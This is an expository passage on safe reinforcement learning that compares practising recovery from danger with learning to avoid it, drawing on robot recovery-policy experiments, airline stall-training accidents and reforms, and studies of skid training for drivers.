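A high value of Q_risk can mean that no action would prevent the violation, or only that the agent's current policies would fail to prevent it. Methods based on dead ends separate these cases by estimating the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. They replace the average over the agent's next action with a minimum, and leave out the discount:

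Q*(s, a) = c + (1 − c) E[min Q*(s′, a′)]

A state is a dead end if Q* is 1 for every action. Fatemi and colleagues used the negative of Q* as their value for patients with sepsis.

Suppose an agent would crash 90% of the time from state A, where the best possible policy would crash 5% of the time. Every policy crashes from state B. Without discounting, the agent's risk is 0.9 in A and 1 in B, so a threshold of 0.3 triggers the recovery policy in both. Practice can make A much safer, but the agent can reduce crashes from B only by staying out of it.

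The lowest achievable risk is harder to estimate, because it depends on actions the agent may never have tried. If no agent has ever escaped from a state, the data cannot show whether it is a dead end or every agent so far has acted badly there. An agent that has only practised avoidance has seen few escapes, so it may treat a state as a dead end when a skilled agent could survive it.

Even a rough estimate of danger has to cover states from which the agent can still recover. Lipton and colleagues first trained their fear model for pole balancing to recognise only states close to a failure. Some agents then survived for millions of steps, while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the model flagged exactly the last five moves before each failure, when it was too late to save the pole, so they extended the range to 20 moves before a failure.

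### When the recovery policy is unreliable

A recovery policy can also make an agent less safe if it often fails. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested this with three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and the Go1, a commercial robot dog. They trained a recovery policy for each robot in advance and left it unchanged. The policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a safe region around its normal upright pose, and returns control once the robot is back inside. The region starts very small and grows during training.

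To test each recovery policy, they recorded the states in which it had to take over during a training run, then ran it again from those states. They also counted falls during training for agents with no recovery policy, for an adapted version of Recovery RL, and for their own method, SafeExplorer. The adapted version pairs outcomes with proposed actions, as in step 5 above, but it uses the safe region instead of a learned risk estimate and has a different learning algorithm, so it is not a test of the original method.

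| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the recovery policy | 99.8–100% | 70.4–91.3% | 97.0–97.4% |
| Falls with no recovery policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with adapted Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The fall counts are averages over ten training runs, while each success rate comes from a single run. On Go1, where the recovery policy was reliable, adapted Recovery RL cut falls by a factor of ten. On Ant, it caused 38% more falls than having no recovery policy, and the robot barely learned the task. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that the agent keeps entering danger because it relies on being rescued, that the rescue often fails, and that the agent never learns to stay out. In separate tests on a two-legged walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery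 policy.

SafeExplorer differs in two main ways. The main policy's reinforcement-learning update uses only the actions that policy chose, so it is not rewarded or penalized for the recovery policy's actions. The main policy also learns to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. With both changes, all ten Ant agents reached the target score, while no version without the second change reached it in more than two of ten runs.

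The range of success rates for Ant comes from two training runs with the same recovery policy. It succeeded 70.4% of the time when the main policy did not copy successful recoveries and 91.3% when it did, because the main policy led it into different kinds of danger. With copying, the robot also left the safe region less often, 16,366 times instead of 35,150. Multiplying each count by its failure rate gives about 1,400 failed recoveries instead of 10,400. This drop came more from entering states that were easier to escape than from leaving the safe region about half as often.

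Falls can also be reduced without a recovery policy. On Ant, a method that has none, and instead tries to keep falls below a set limit, had 838 falls, about as few as SafeExplorer, but scored less than half as high. Training the recovery policy also causes falls, 17,723 of them for Ant. When training falls are counted, SafeExplorer reduces falls by a factor of 2 instead of 43 on Ant, 21 instead of 255 on HalfCheetah, and 2.8 instead of 21 on Go1, compared with using no recovery policy. Only the first robot has to go through all the training falls, since others can reuse the same recovery policy.

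### Switching the recovery policy off

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the trained agents with the recovery policy switched off. On Go1, agents trained with adapted Recovery RL had been much safer during training than agents that never had a recovery policy, but in this test they fell 1,593 times, compared with 1,113 for the others. This is good evidence that protection can stop an agent from learning to stay safe on its own.

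A second set of Go1 runs supports this explanation. In those runs, the safe region was so wide that the recovery policy almost never acted, and the two kinds of agent fell about equally often in the test (1,074 and 1,054 times). The effect may depend on the robot, however, since the two kinds of agent did about equally well alone on HalfCheetah.

With the recovery policy off, SafeExplorer's agents coped better than the others. On Ant they fell 90 times, compared with 939 for agents that had never had a recovery policy and 972 for adapted Recovery RL. On Go1 they fell 912 times, fewer than either of the others but still often, and in another set of runs their score dropped by about 11% when the recovery policy was off.

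Part of the reason is that the safe region grows during training, which gradually removes the recovery policy's protection. By the end, HalfCheetah's region included every state short of a fall, so the recovery policy could no longer act. Ant's region extended down to a body height of about 0.34 metres, close to the 0.30 metres that counts as a fall. The main policy therefore had to handle more and more dangerous states by itself. Making the region large from the start worked badly. On Ant, SafeExplorer had 30,305 falls with a region of constant size and 1,058 with one that grew steadily. But growing the region gradually was not enough, because adapted Recovery RL used the same schedule and still failed on Ant.

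An agent that rarely falls in this test may be avoiding danger rather than recovering from it. Without the recovery policy, SafeExplorer's Ant agents spent only about 0.02% of their steps outside the safe region, so they were mostly avoiding danger. Daneshmand and colleagues ran only the recovery policy, not the main policy, from the recorded hazardous states, so the main policy's recovery rate from those states is unknown.

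### Starting in danger

If its training episodes begin in hazardous states, an agent practises recovery no matter how good it is at avoiding danger. Daneshmand and colleagues trained their recovery policies this way, starting from random heights, tilts and joint positions. Go1 started at a tilt of up to 18 degrees forwards, backwards or sideways, off balance but not yet fallen.

Humanoid robots can learn from worse positions, as Fu and colleagues' robot did when it learned to get up from the ground.

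That robot needed a reward for the right movements as well as starts from fallen positions. Daneshmand and colleagues blame Ant's weak recovery policy on a reward that penalised strong movements, which a robot may need to regain its balance.

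## What happened when pilots learned to prevent stalls but not to recover from them?

Airline pilots once practiced responding to the first warning of a stall, but most had little practice at getting an airliner out of one. Their training was like that of a robot whose practice runs stop just before it gets into danger. After two crashes in 2009, regulators began to require training in recovery as well.

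A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical value, beyond which the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the wing stalls. Lift falls, drag rises and the pilot has less control over roll, even if the engines are running normally. Stalls usually follow a loss of speed, because a slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay level.

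To recover from a stall, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack by pushing the control column forward and lowering the nose. The aircraft loses height but gains speed. Many pilots instead pull back, which keeps the wing stalled. Bürki-Cohen, in *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, attributes this to an instinctive desire to get further from the ground.

The pilot also has to wait before levelling off. Rosenkrans (2013), in *Worth the Wait*, quotes a captain at the cargo airline UPS who had practised recoveries in a simulator. The aircraft stalled at 130 to 140 knots and would stall again if he pulled up at 170, so he had to wait until it reached about 200. He was struck by how strong the urge was to pull up too early.

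### How airlines taught stalls before 2009

In the standard exercise, called an "approach to stall", the pilot slowed the aircraft until the first warning and recovered before the wing stalled. Paul Kolisch, an airline captain quoted by Rosenkrans, called it choreography, because it followed a script and pilots usually flew it by hand. It took place at 5,000 to 10,000 feet, while recent accidents had begun at quite different heights. Pilots knew the warning was coming, and the exercise did not include the autopilot suddenly disconnecting.

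Examiners judged the recovery largely by how little height the pilot lost. At the regional airline Colgan Air, instructors told pilots to stay within 100 feet of their assigned altitude, and some examiners failed anyone who did not. After one of Colgan's aircraft crashed, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) watched recoveries of this kind in a simulator. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reports that height changes ranged from a loss of 50 feet to a gain of about 120 feet, with no large control movements.

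Pilots could meet the 100-foot standard because the wing had not yet stalled. In a full stall, they have to lower the nose and accept a much larger loss of height, so the habit of protecting height hinders recovery. Ransbury (2011), in *Pilot Project*, argues that this habit led pilots in real stalls to keep pulling back on the controls. The explanation is plausible, but Ransbury runs a company that sells stall training, and the article includes no measurements to support it.

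Colgan's aircraft also had two devices to protect against stalls. A stick shaker vibrates the control column as a stall approaches, and a stick pusher moves the column forward if the wing does stall. The simulator syllabus did not include the pusher. One instructor demonstrated it anyway, and told the NTSB that most pilots tried to overpower it. In Rosenkrans's article, Lou Németh of the simulator manufacturer CAE suggests that pilots do this because the check before each flight requires them to hold the column against the pusher, so they regularly practise the opposite of what they should do in the air.

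This training was meant to lower the entry rate p, the chance of getting into a stall, and did little to raise the recovery rate r. It may also have weakened a skill that pilots already had, since they had practised stalls in light aircraft when they learned to fly. We cannot tell from the accidents whether it did, because they do not show how well the same pilots would have recovered years earlier.

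### Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, at 2,300 feet with the autopilot on. The captain reduced engine power almost to idle to slow down for landing. The airspeed fell from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute, and neither pilot reacted to the signs on the instruments.

At 131 knots the stick shaker started and the autopilot disconnected. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's report show what followed.

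1. The control column moved back 0.4 seconds after the shaker started. About a second later, the power levers moved forward.
2. The nose rose, and the aircraft rolled 45 degrees to the left and then back to the right.
3. The stick pusher activated about seven seconds after the first warning. The captain pulled against it.
4. The first officer retracted the flaps, which reduced the lift available at low speed.
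5. The aircraft rolled to 105 degrees, past the vertical. The pusher activated twice more.
6. The aircraft hit a house about 27 seconds after the first warning. All 49 people on board died, and so did one person on the ground.

The wing had not stalled when the stick shaker started, so the captain needed only the response that Colgan had taught. The NTSB concluded that he caused the stall by pulling back on the controls, and that ice on the aircraft had little effect on the crew's ability to fly it. It found his actions inconsistent with his training and consistent with "startle and confusion".

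Colgan 3407 is therefore only partly a case of learning prevention without recovery. The captain failed to prevent the stall, despite having practised responding to that warning. He then resisted the stick pusher in a full stall, and his training had not covered recovery from one. The NTSB criticised the training for this omission and for not fully preparing the crew for an unexpected stall.

The stall may have been recoverable when it began. In the simulator, a pilot repeated the approach, pulled the nose up from 10 to 30 degrees until the stick pusher activated, and then recovered. But that pilot knew what was coming, and the manoeuvre may have gone beyond the range in which the simulator matched the real aircraft.

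Recovery training does not explain why the plane got so slow. The pilots chatted during the descent, when the rules forbid it, and failed to monitor their speed. They were probably tired, although the NTSB could not determine how much this mattered. The captain had long been weak at basic instrument flying, and his employer had not dealt with the problem. The airspeed display also lacked an amber band that could have alerted the crew sooner.

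Colgan's winter training included a NASA film about ice on the tail, which can cause the tail to stall instead of the wing. Pilots recover from a tail stall by pulling back and reducing the flaps, which would have been wrong here but resembles what this crew did. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was attempting this recovery, and found no evidence that the Q400 could suffer a tail stall, but it warned that the film could mislead pilots. A pilot who has learned several recoveries also has to recognise which one the situation calls for.

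### Air France 447

Less than four months later, on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the French investigator, the BEA, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected as a result, the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the pilots made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

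Those inputs raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the pilots neither recognised the stall nor recovered from it. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of leaving its cruising altitude, as AeroSafety World (2012) reports, and all 228 people on board died.

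The co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. This gap differs from the one in Colgan's training. The loss of airspeed readings was temporary, and the crew's response to it caused the stall. They needed practice at handling the original fault as much as at recovering from the stall.

The crew had far more height to recover in than the Colgan pilots, but their stall became much deeper. Jacques Drappier, a training adviser at Airbus, told a 2013 conference that the aircraft had entered "a totally different regime" and that nobody was ready to train pilots there. According to Rosenkrans, he thought training should go only as far as it was still valuable. Simulators of the time might therefore have been unable to teach recovery from the later part of this stall.

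Several causes lay outside the pilots' training. Authorities knew that ice could block this type of probe but had not yet required airlines to replace it. Cooperation between the pilots broke down. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured airspeed became extremely low and could start again when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

### What regulators changed

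US law changed first, with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Extension Act of 2010. In 2012 the FAA, the US regulator, issued new guidance on stalls and stick pushers. A 2013 rule then required airlines to give pilots guided practice recovering from full stalls in a simulator, as well as practice handling other upsets and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

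An upset is an unintended departure from an aircraft's normal range of attitude or speed. The industry's definition, which Ransbury quotes, covers pitch of more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, bank of more than 45 degrees, and any speed inappropriate for the conditions. The new training is called upset prevention and recovery training, or UPRT.

In 2014 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published Doc 10011, a manual on training pilots to prevent and recover from upsets, such as stalls. The manual combines classroom teaching with practice in simulators and, for pilots training for a commercial licence, in real aircraft. Since December 2019, European rules have required new airline pilots to take an advanced course that includes at least three hours of instruction in an aircraft.

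The FAA's 2015 stall guidance gives a recovery procedure for most airliners. Landman, Groen and colleagues set out the steps in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*.

1. Disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle.
2. Push the nose down until the signs of a stall disappear, using the pitch trim if necessary.
3. Roll the wings level.
4. Apply thrust as needed.
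5. Retract the speed brakes.
6. Return to the desired flight path.

In the recovery procedure, pilots lower the nose before levelling the wings because a stalled wing responds poorly to roll control. The procedure has no target for height loss, and Kolisch argued that training standards should not set one, since the loss depends on how the stall began. His airline, Pinnacle, had pilots practise stalls at both high and low altitude, usually starting with the autopilot on.

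Much of UPRT is still about prevention, including monitoring the instruments and recognising an upset early. Its designers have disagreed about how far recovery practice should go. The US pilots' union wanted every pilot to experience full stalls in a simulator, while Drappier wanted to stop short of the deepest ones. A simulator can teach the wrong response if it behaves differently from the aircraft, and the FAA has told airlines not to use such simulators for UPRT, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

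### Can pilots still recover when a stall surprises them?

The captain of Colgan 3407 failed to do something he had practised, so adding more exercises might not help if pilots always know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in 2013 by presenting airline pilots with abnormal events, both as they appear in training and without warning. According to a summary by Landman and colleagues, pilots took longer to respond when the events came without warning and had considerable difficulty applying procedures they knew. But Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised the pilots.

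Landman and colleagues included such a check in an experiment published in 2017. They recruited 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, taught them the FAA procedure, and let them practise eight recoveries in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot's knowledge.

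In one test, the pilots knew a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and a study of disorientation had begun. Just as this stall started, the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, so they were looking away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and half had the unexpected one first. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 on average for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one.

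Landman and colleagues then checked the simulator's records for four parts of the procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed the nose down before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed far enough and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
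| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and no pilot did better on these measures when surprised. The largest drop was in pushing the nose down first, the most important step, even though the pilots had practised the procedure minutes earlier. Landman and colleagues attribute this to the time and effort a pilot needs to replace a mistaken idea of what is happening before applying the right procedure.

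But every pilot recovered from both stalls. The surprise raised the average height loss only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to first respond instead of 2.0, though part of this delay probably came from looking away. The experiment therefore shows worse technique but not more failures. With only 20 pilots, however, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures even if the true failure rate were 14%.

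The results also don't show whether better training would protect pilots from surprise. Many pilots missed parts of the procedure even when they expected the stall, so they had not fully mastered it. Landman and colleagues recommend varied and unpredictable exercises but did not test them.

### Does simulator practice help in a real aircraft?

An early comparison gave little support to upset training. *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report* (Gawron and Jones, 2002) describes a NASA study of 40 pilots in their first year at US airlines, in five groups of eight. One group had neither upset training nor aerobatic experience. The other four had aerobatic experience only, upset training in a classroom and simulator only, both, or upset training in a specially equipped aircraft.

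All 40 pilots recovered from an upset caused by wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Gawron and Jones take this as a sign that training works, but the pilots without upset training recovered too, so the result isn't evidence for upset training in particular. Recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate, and few pilots knew how to use bank to lower a nose that was too high. The five groups did not differ significantly across the study's eight upsets, but with eight pilots per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

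Two later FAA-funded studies tested student pilots who already had an instrument rating but no aerobatic experience. The first, *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009), gave one group ten hours in a classroom and ten hours on the desktop program Microsoft Flight Simulator. A control group had no upset training. Each student then flew in a real aircraft with a safety pilot, who put it into four different upsets while the student's eyes were closed. The student opened them on command and tried to recover.

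In the first round of flights, with 28 trained and 30 untrained students, the trained group used the controls better but lost no less height than the untrained group. Rogers and colleagues blamed this partly on their teaching, so they changed the lessons to stress faster and larger control movements and tested 25 trained and 26 untrained new students. This time the trained students lost less height on average in all four upsets, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. The second round also used a different aircraft and slightly different upsets, so the revised lessons may not account for the whole change.

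In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, Leland, Rogers and colleagues (2009) added a group that also trained in a centrifuge simulator, which spins to reproduce the forces of an upset. The table shows each group's average height loss in feet, next to the smallest loss seen while the safety pilots were training for the tests.

| Upset | No upset training | Desktop simulator | Desktop and centrifuge | Smallest loss by safety pilots |
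|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 | 565 | 600 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 340 | 331 | 213 | gained 50 |
| Nose low, inverted | 1,069 | 949 | 885 | 350 |
| Nose high, inverted | 465 | 382 | 368 | gained 30 |

The centrifuge group did significantly better than the desktop group in only one upset. That may understate the value of the centrifuge, because motion sickness cut the students' time in it from the planned five hours to about 2.5. Some of them also flew the test up to four weeks after training, while the desktop group flew it soon after training.

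Simulator practice improved the students' technique but left them far from expert. In the upright, nose-low upset, desktop training closed about a third of the gap between the untrained average and the best recovery by a safety pilot. Rogers and colleagues think pilots find it hard to make large control movements under stress because they spend their careers making small, gentle ones. The desktop program also responded unrealistically near a stall, where accurate practice matters most.

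The averages in the table leave out failed recoveries, which matter most for safety. In the second round, six trained and eight untrained students failed to recover from the inverted, nose-low upset, and the safety pilot took over before the aircraft went too fast. Roughly 76% of the trained students and 69% of the untrained students recovered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trained students also had more flying experience, averaging about 200 hours compared with 160.

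These students had much more upset training than airline pilots usually received at the time. Rogers and colleagues put the usual amount at about four hours in a classroom and perhaps one in a simulator. Airline pilots have far more flying experience, but most of it is in gentle, level flight. Good results straight after a course also don't show how long the skill lasts. Most pilots surveyed after training in a specially equipped Learjet felt that their ability to recover had greatly improved, but could not recall various details of what they had learned.

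### Has UPRT reduced accidents?

The experiments show that practice can improve how pilots handle an upset in a test, but not that UPRT has reduced accidents. The strongest results come from student pilots in light aircraft who knew an upset was coming, and even for them the effect on the recovery rate is uncertain. The experiment that surprised airline pilots measured the effect of surprise rather than training.

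Loss of control was a large enough problem to justify the effort. According to Rogers and colleagues, it caused almost a quarter of airline crashes worldwide from 1998 to 2007 and nearly 40% of the deaths. But crashes are so rare in any one country that a fall in their number is hard to interpret. If a country's airlines average two fatal stall accidents per decade and UPRT halves that rate, the chance of a decade with none is about 37% (e⁻¹), compared with 14% (e⁻²) if the training has no effect. A decade without a fatal stall accident would therefore be less than three times as likely if the training worked than if it didn't.

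A fall in accidents could also have other causes. The 2010 law changed many aspects of pilot licensing and training at once, and the NTSB called for better monitoring by crews, airspeed warnings and fatigue management. All of these could reduce stalls without making pilots better at recovering from them.

Stall warnings in everyday flights would be more informative than crashes because they are more common. The NTSB recommended that airlines routinely analyse their flight recorder data. Researchers could use this data to measure how often crews trigger a stall warning and whether they respond by lowering the nose, which would help them distinguish better prevention from better recovery.

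## Can practising recovery make an agent worse at avoiding danger?

Practising recovery should raise the recovery rate r, but it may also raise the entry rate p. Pilots have to stall the aircraft to practise recovering from a stall, and drivers have to make the car skid to practise recovering from a skid. An agent that trusts its ability to recover may take more risks. It may get used to ignoring warnings, since many exercises begin by letting one pass. It may also learn a recovery that is wrong for the situation it later meets, and turn a harmless disturbance into a dangerous one.

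### How many extra entries would cancel the gain?

Suppose practice changes the entry rate from p₀ to p₁ and the recovery rate from r₀ to r₁, while the cost of the harm stays at C. The expected loss per episode goes from p₀(1 − r₀)C to p₁(1 − r₁)C, so practice reduces the loss only if

p₁ / p₀ < (1 − r₀) / (1 − r₁)

If practice raises r from 50% to 80%, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 0.2, so entries must rise 2.5-fold to cancel the gain. When r starts lower, a smaller rise in entries cancels the same 30-point gain. If r goes from 10% to 40%, a 50% rise is enough, whereas if r goes from 65% to 95%, entries must rise sevenfold. A relatively small rise in entries can therefore cancel the benefit of a short course that leaves people still poor at recovery.

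The condition also assumes that the new entries are no worse than the old ones. A driver who takes icy bends faster will skid at higher speed, so a crash will do more damage. If C rises by half, the break-even point in the first example falls from 2.5 to about 1.7.

Accident rates reflect the product p(1 − r), where p is the chance of entering danger and r is the chance of recovering from it, so they can show whether a course helped overall but not how. A course that leaves the accident rate unchanged may have changed neither p nor r, or it may have cut the chance of failing to recover by a fifth and raised the chance of entering danger by a quarter, which cancel out because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

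### Skid training and overconfidence

In 1979 Norway split its driver training into two phases and introduced courses in driving on slippery roads and in the dark. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) found that the first-phase courses had no effect on accident risk. In the second phase, the course on driving in the dark reduced accidents, but the slippery-road course increased them for a couple of years. Both effects appeared only among men. Because the two second-phase courses had opposite effects, the increase probably had something to do with the skid training itself, not just with taking more lessons.

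According to *Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008), Glad suggested that because the course concentrated on car-handling skills, men may have come away overestimating those skills and less wary of ice. This is only a possibility, since accident figures don't show what the drivers believed. In a later study of heavy-vehicle drivers, Christensen and Glad (1996) made three comparisons between those who had taken a slippery-road course and those who hadn't. All three again suggested a higher accident risk after the course, but only one of the increases was statistically significant.

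Recovery practice can increase accidents even if nobody becomes overconfident. Suppose a shortcut over ice saves three minutes but carries a 10% chance of a skid, and the driver would give up 100 minutes to avoid a crash. If the driver recovers from half of all skids, the shortcut carries a 5% chance of a crash, which is as bad to the driver as losing five minutes, so it isn't worth taking. If practice raises the recovery rate to 80%, the expected loss falls to two minutes. The driver now takes the shortcut, and the chance of crashing on the ice rises from zero to 2%. A reinforcement-learning agent would make the same choice if its reward put the same values on time and crashes. The choice is sensible by the driver's own standards, but a crash may also harm other people on the road.

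Drivers do worse if they overestimate how much they have improved. Suppose a course reduces their sense of danger by 60% but the real danger by only 20%. If they then speed up until the road feels as dangerous as it did before the course, and speed raises perceived and real danger in the same proportion, the real danger will be twice what it was before the course (0.8 / 0.4 = 2).

Finland tried to avoid this problem when it made skid training compulsory in 1990. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021) reports that the designers stressed awareness of risk, including staying off slippery roads altogether, more than car handling. Katila and colleagues (2004) evaluated the change by surveying about 30,000 new drivers, half licensed in 1989, just before the change, and half in 1990. After allowing for the general trend in accidents, they found no significant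 change in crashes on slippery roads.

In a second survey, of about 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the new course were more confident about driving on slippery roads and less afraid of it. The course therefore raised confidence despite its design, but crashes did not increase. Katila and colleagues argue that safety depends on how drivers use their skills and that confidence is not dangerous in itself. The two groups got their licences in different years, so another difference between those years could have hidden a small effect on crashes in either direction.

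A Swedish experiment in 1996 compared two ways of teaching the same manoeuvre, braking and swerving on a slippery surface. Instructors trained 53 learner drivers for 30 minutes each. They tried to make one randomly chosen group as skilled as possible, and to show the other that its skill in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the first group rated its own skill higher than the second did, but the two groups performed equally well. The experiment did not measure how the drivers later drove on the road, and half an hour is very little practice.

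The Dutch road safety institute SWOV gives a similar account in *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition*. Correcting a skid requires complex and sometimes counterintuitive actions. Skid courses are too short to make these automatic, but people leave thinking they have mastered them. In the break-even condition, the course barely changes r, so even a small rise in p makes it harmful.

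Teachers and learners may also have different ideas of what a skid course is for. *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996) notes that special courses for slippery roads had mostly failed. To explain why, it compares how much importance instructors and students in four Nordic countries gave to anticipating a skid and to manoeuvring out of one.

Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg evaluated a Norwegian course that tried to deal with overconfidence by treating learners according to their attitudes. In one braking demonstration, instructors typically put risk-takers in a car that was meant to fail and cautious learners in one that was meant to succeed. Learners on the new course had 28% more accidents per kilometre on slippery roads than those on the ordinary skid course. But with only 169 learners, the 95% confidence interval ran from 29% fewer to 84% more, so the trial did not show whether the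 approach helped.

Voluntary courses are even harder to evaluate, because the people who take them may differ from those who don't. Farmer and Wells (2015) report in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* that only 234 of 1,481 American teenagers took a skid-avoidance course available to them after basic driver education.

Training focused on avoidance has had better results in at least one country. Beanland and Huemmer describe a Danish curriculum, introduced in 1986, that added defensive driving and hazard recognition to traffic law and basic car control. In their first 18 months, drivers trained this way had 17% fewer crashes with other vehicles and 31% fewer while manoeuvring, after adjustment for how much they drove. Single-vehicle crashes, which would include many skids, did not change significantly.

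### Do pilots learn to ignore warnings?

To prevent a stall, pilots must react to the first warning, but to practise recovering from a full stall, they may have to let several warnings pass. Some training experts worry that this teaches the wrong habit. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this in a moving simulator with 40 pilots from one airline, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*

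Each pilot practised 12 recoveries, half at 10,000 feet and half at 38,000. They intervened at one of three points: the low-speed alert, the stick shaker, or a 45-degree roll caused by the stall. One group of 20 brought the aircraft to that point themselves, by cutting the power and not responding to the earlier warnings. The other 20 began with the simulator paused at the same point, and had to respond as soon as it started moving.

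All the pilots faced an announced stall before the training and a surprise one after it. The surprise stall came during a climb after take-off, when a strong gust hit just as the pilot looked away to change a setting. The table gives each group's average for both stalls.

| Measure | Flew past the warnings | Responded at once | Did the change differ significantly between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
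| Time until the pilot pushed the nose down | 1.38 → 2.36 seconds | 1.13 → 2.49 seconds | No |
| Lowest vertical load (1 g is normal; lower means a harder push) | 0.41 → 0.50 g | 0.44 → 0.39 g | Yes |
| Time pressure the pilot felt, out of 100 | 46.5 → 66.3 | 51.5 → 52.8 | Yes |
| Stress the pilot felt, out of 100 | 46.8 → 55.3 | 37.9 → 50.8 | No |

The pilots who had flown past the warnings reacted to the surprise stall slightly sooner than the others, although the difference could easily be chance. From the reported standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half a second sooner to about 0.2 seconds later. That makes a large delay unlikely. (Reaction times rose in both groups partly because the clock started at the stick shaker in the first test and at the gust in the second.)

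The same pilots may also have become better at recognising a stall. In a separate test, pilots from both groups judged whether each of six situations was a stall. The median score was 100% for those who had flown past the warnings and 83% for those who had always responded at once, a difference just short of statistical significance. The groups differed most clearly in a case where the aircraft shook because it was flying too fast. Four pilots in the second group mistook this for a stall, and none in the first did. Lowering the nose, as they would in a stall, would have made the aircraft fly even faster.

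But the pilots who had flown past the warnings felt more rushed when the surprise stall came. They had controlled the pace themselves in training, so a sudden stall may have differed more from what they had practised. They also pushed the nose down less hard. Landman and colleagues note that this could mean either smoother control or hesitation, and recommend that pilots practise both stalls they fly into and sudden handovers.

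The researchers describe the study as exploratory. They tested many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some significant results may be due to chance. Starting the paused simulator may have given one group some practice at being surprised, and a simulator is less stressful than a real stall. The pilots were also experienced professionals, so a short session is unlikely to change their habits much. A fuller report on the experiment, *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), puts the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at 68% to 82%, depending on the test. It also describes a false stall alarm, to which the two groups responded similarly.

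Both groups practised recovery, so the experiment compares two ways of practising it rather than practice with no practice. A gust caused every stall, so the experiment also doesn't measure how often pilots get into one. It does provide evidence against the worry that flying past a warning in training makes pilots slower to respond to a real one.

A second experiment gives that worry a little more support. In *Negative transfer of training: Simulator study into the effects of overruled pilot decision making* (2023), Landman, Mol and colleagues played a terrain alarm to 19 commercial pilots as they turned near a mountain ridge. The instructor told them they should normally respond, but could carry on this time to practise following an instruction from air traffic control. Another 19 pilots flew the same exercises without the alarm. When the alarm later sounded unexpectedly for everyone, 13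 of the pilots who had ignored it in training responded, compared with 12 of the others.

Six of the 19 pilots told to ignore the alarm in training said this had influenced their later decision. Four of them carried on towards the runway, and the other two responded after 6.6 and 4.7 seconds, compared with a group average of 2.7. Their comments are some evidence that the instruction had an effect, but seven pilots who had never ignored the alarm in training also carried on, usually because they could see the mountains and thought the alarm was false. Some of the six might have done the same without the instructor's influence. Landman and colleagues nevertheless recommend that instructors who overrule a pilot in this way explain why and make clear that the pilot's own decision was right. The instructor in this experiment had already told the pilots that they should normally respond to the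 alarm.

### When the practised recovery is wrong

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 took off from New York and met turbulence in the wake of a Boeing 747. The first officer, who was flying, moved the rudder hard from side to side. This put so much load on the tail fin that it broke off. All 260 people on board Flight 587 and five people on the ground died.

In its 2004 report, the NTSB found that the first officer's rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive. It listed the A300's rudder system design, which was sensitive at high speed, and parts of American's upset training programme as contributing factors. In one simulator exercise, wake turbulence rolled a large airliner past 90 degrees while the pilot's controls were briefly disabled without the pilot knowing. The NTSB concluded that this could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of the effects of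 wake turbulence and led him to associate it with aggressive recovery. A captain who had flown with him years earlier recalled him using the rudder forcefully in wake turbulence and citing the training programme as his reason.

That recollection makes the link to training more plausible, but one pilot's behaviour cannot show how much the training contributed. The NTSB also blamed the aircraft's design, and American put more of the blame on it.

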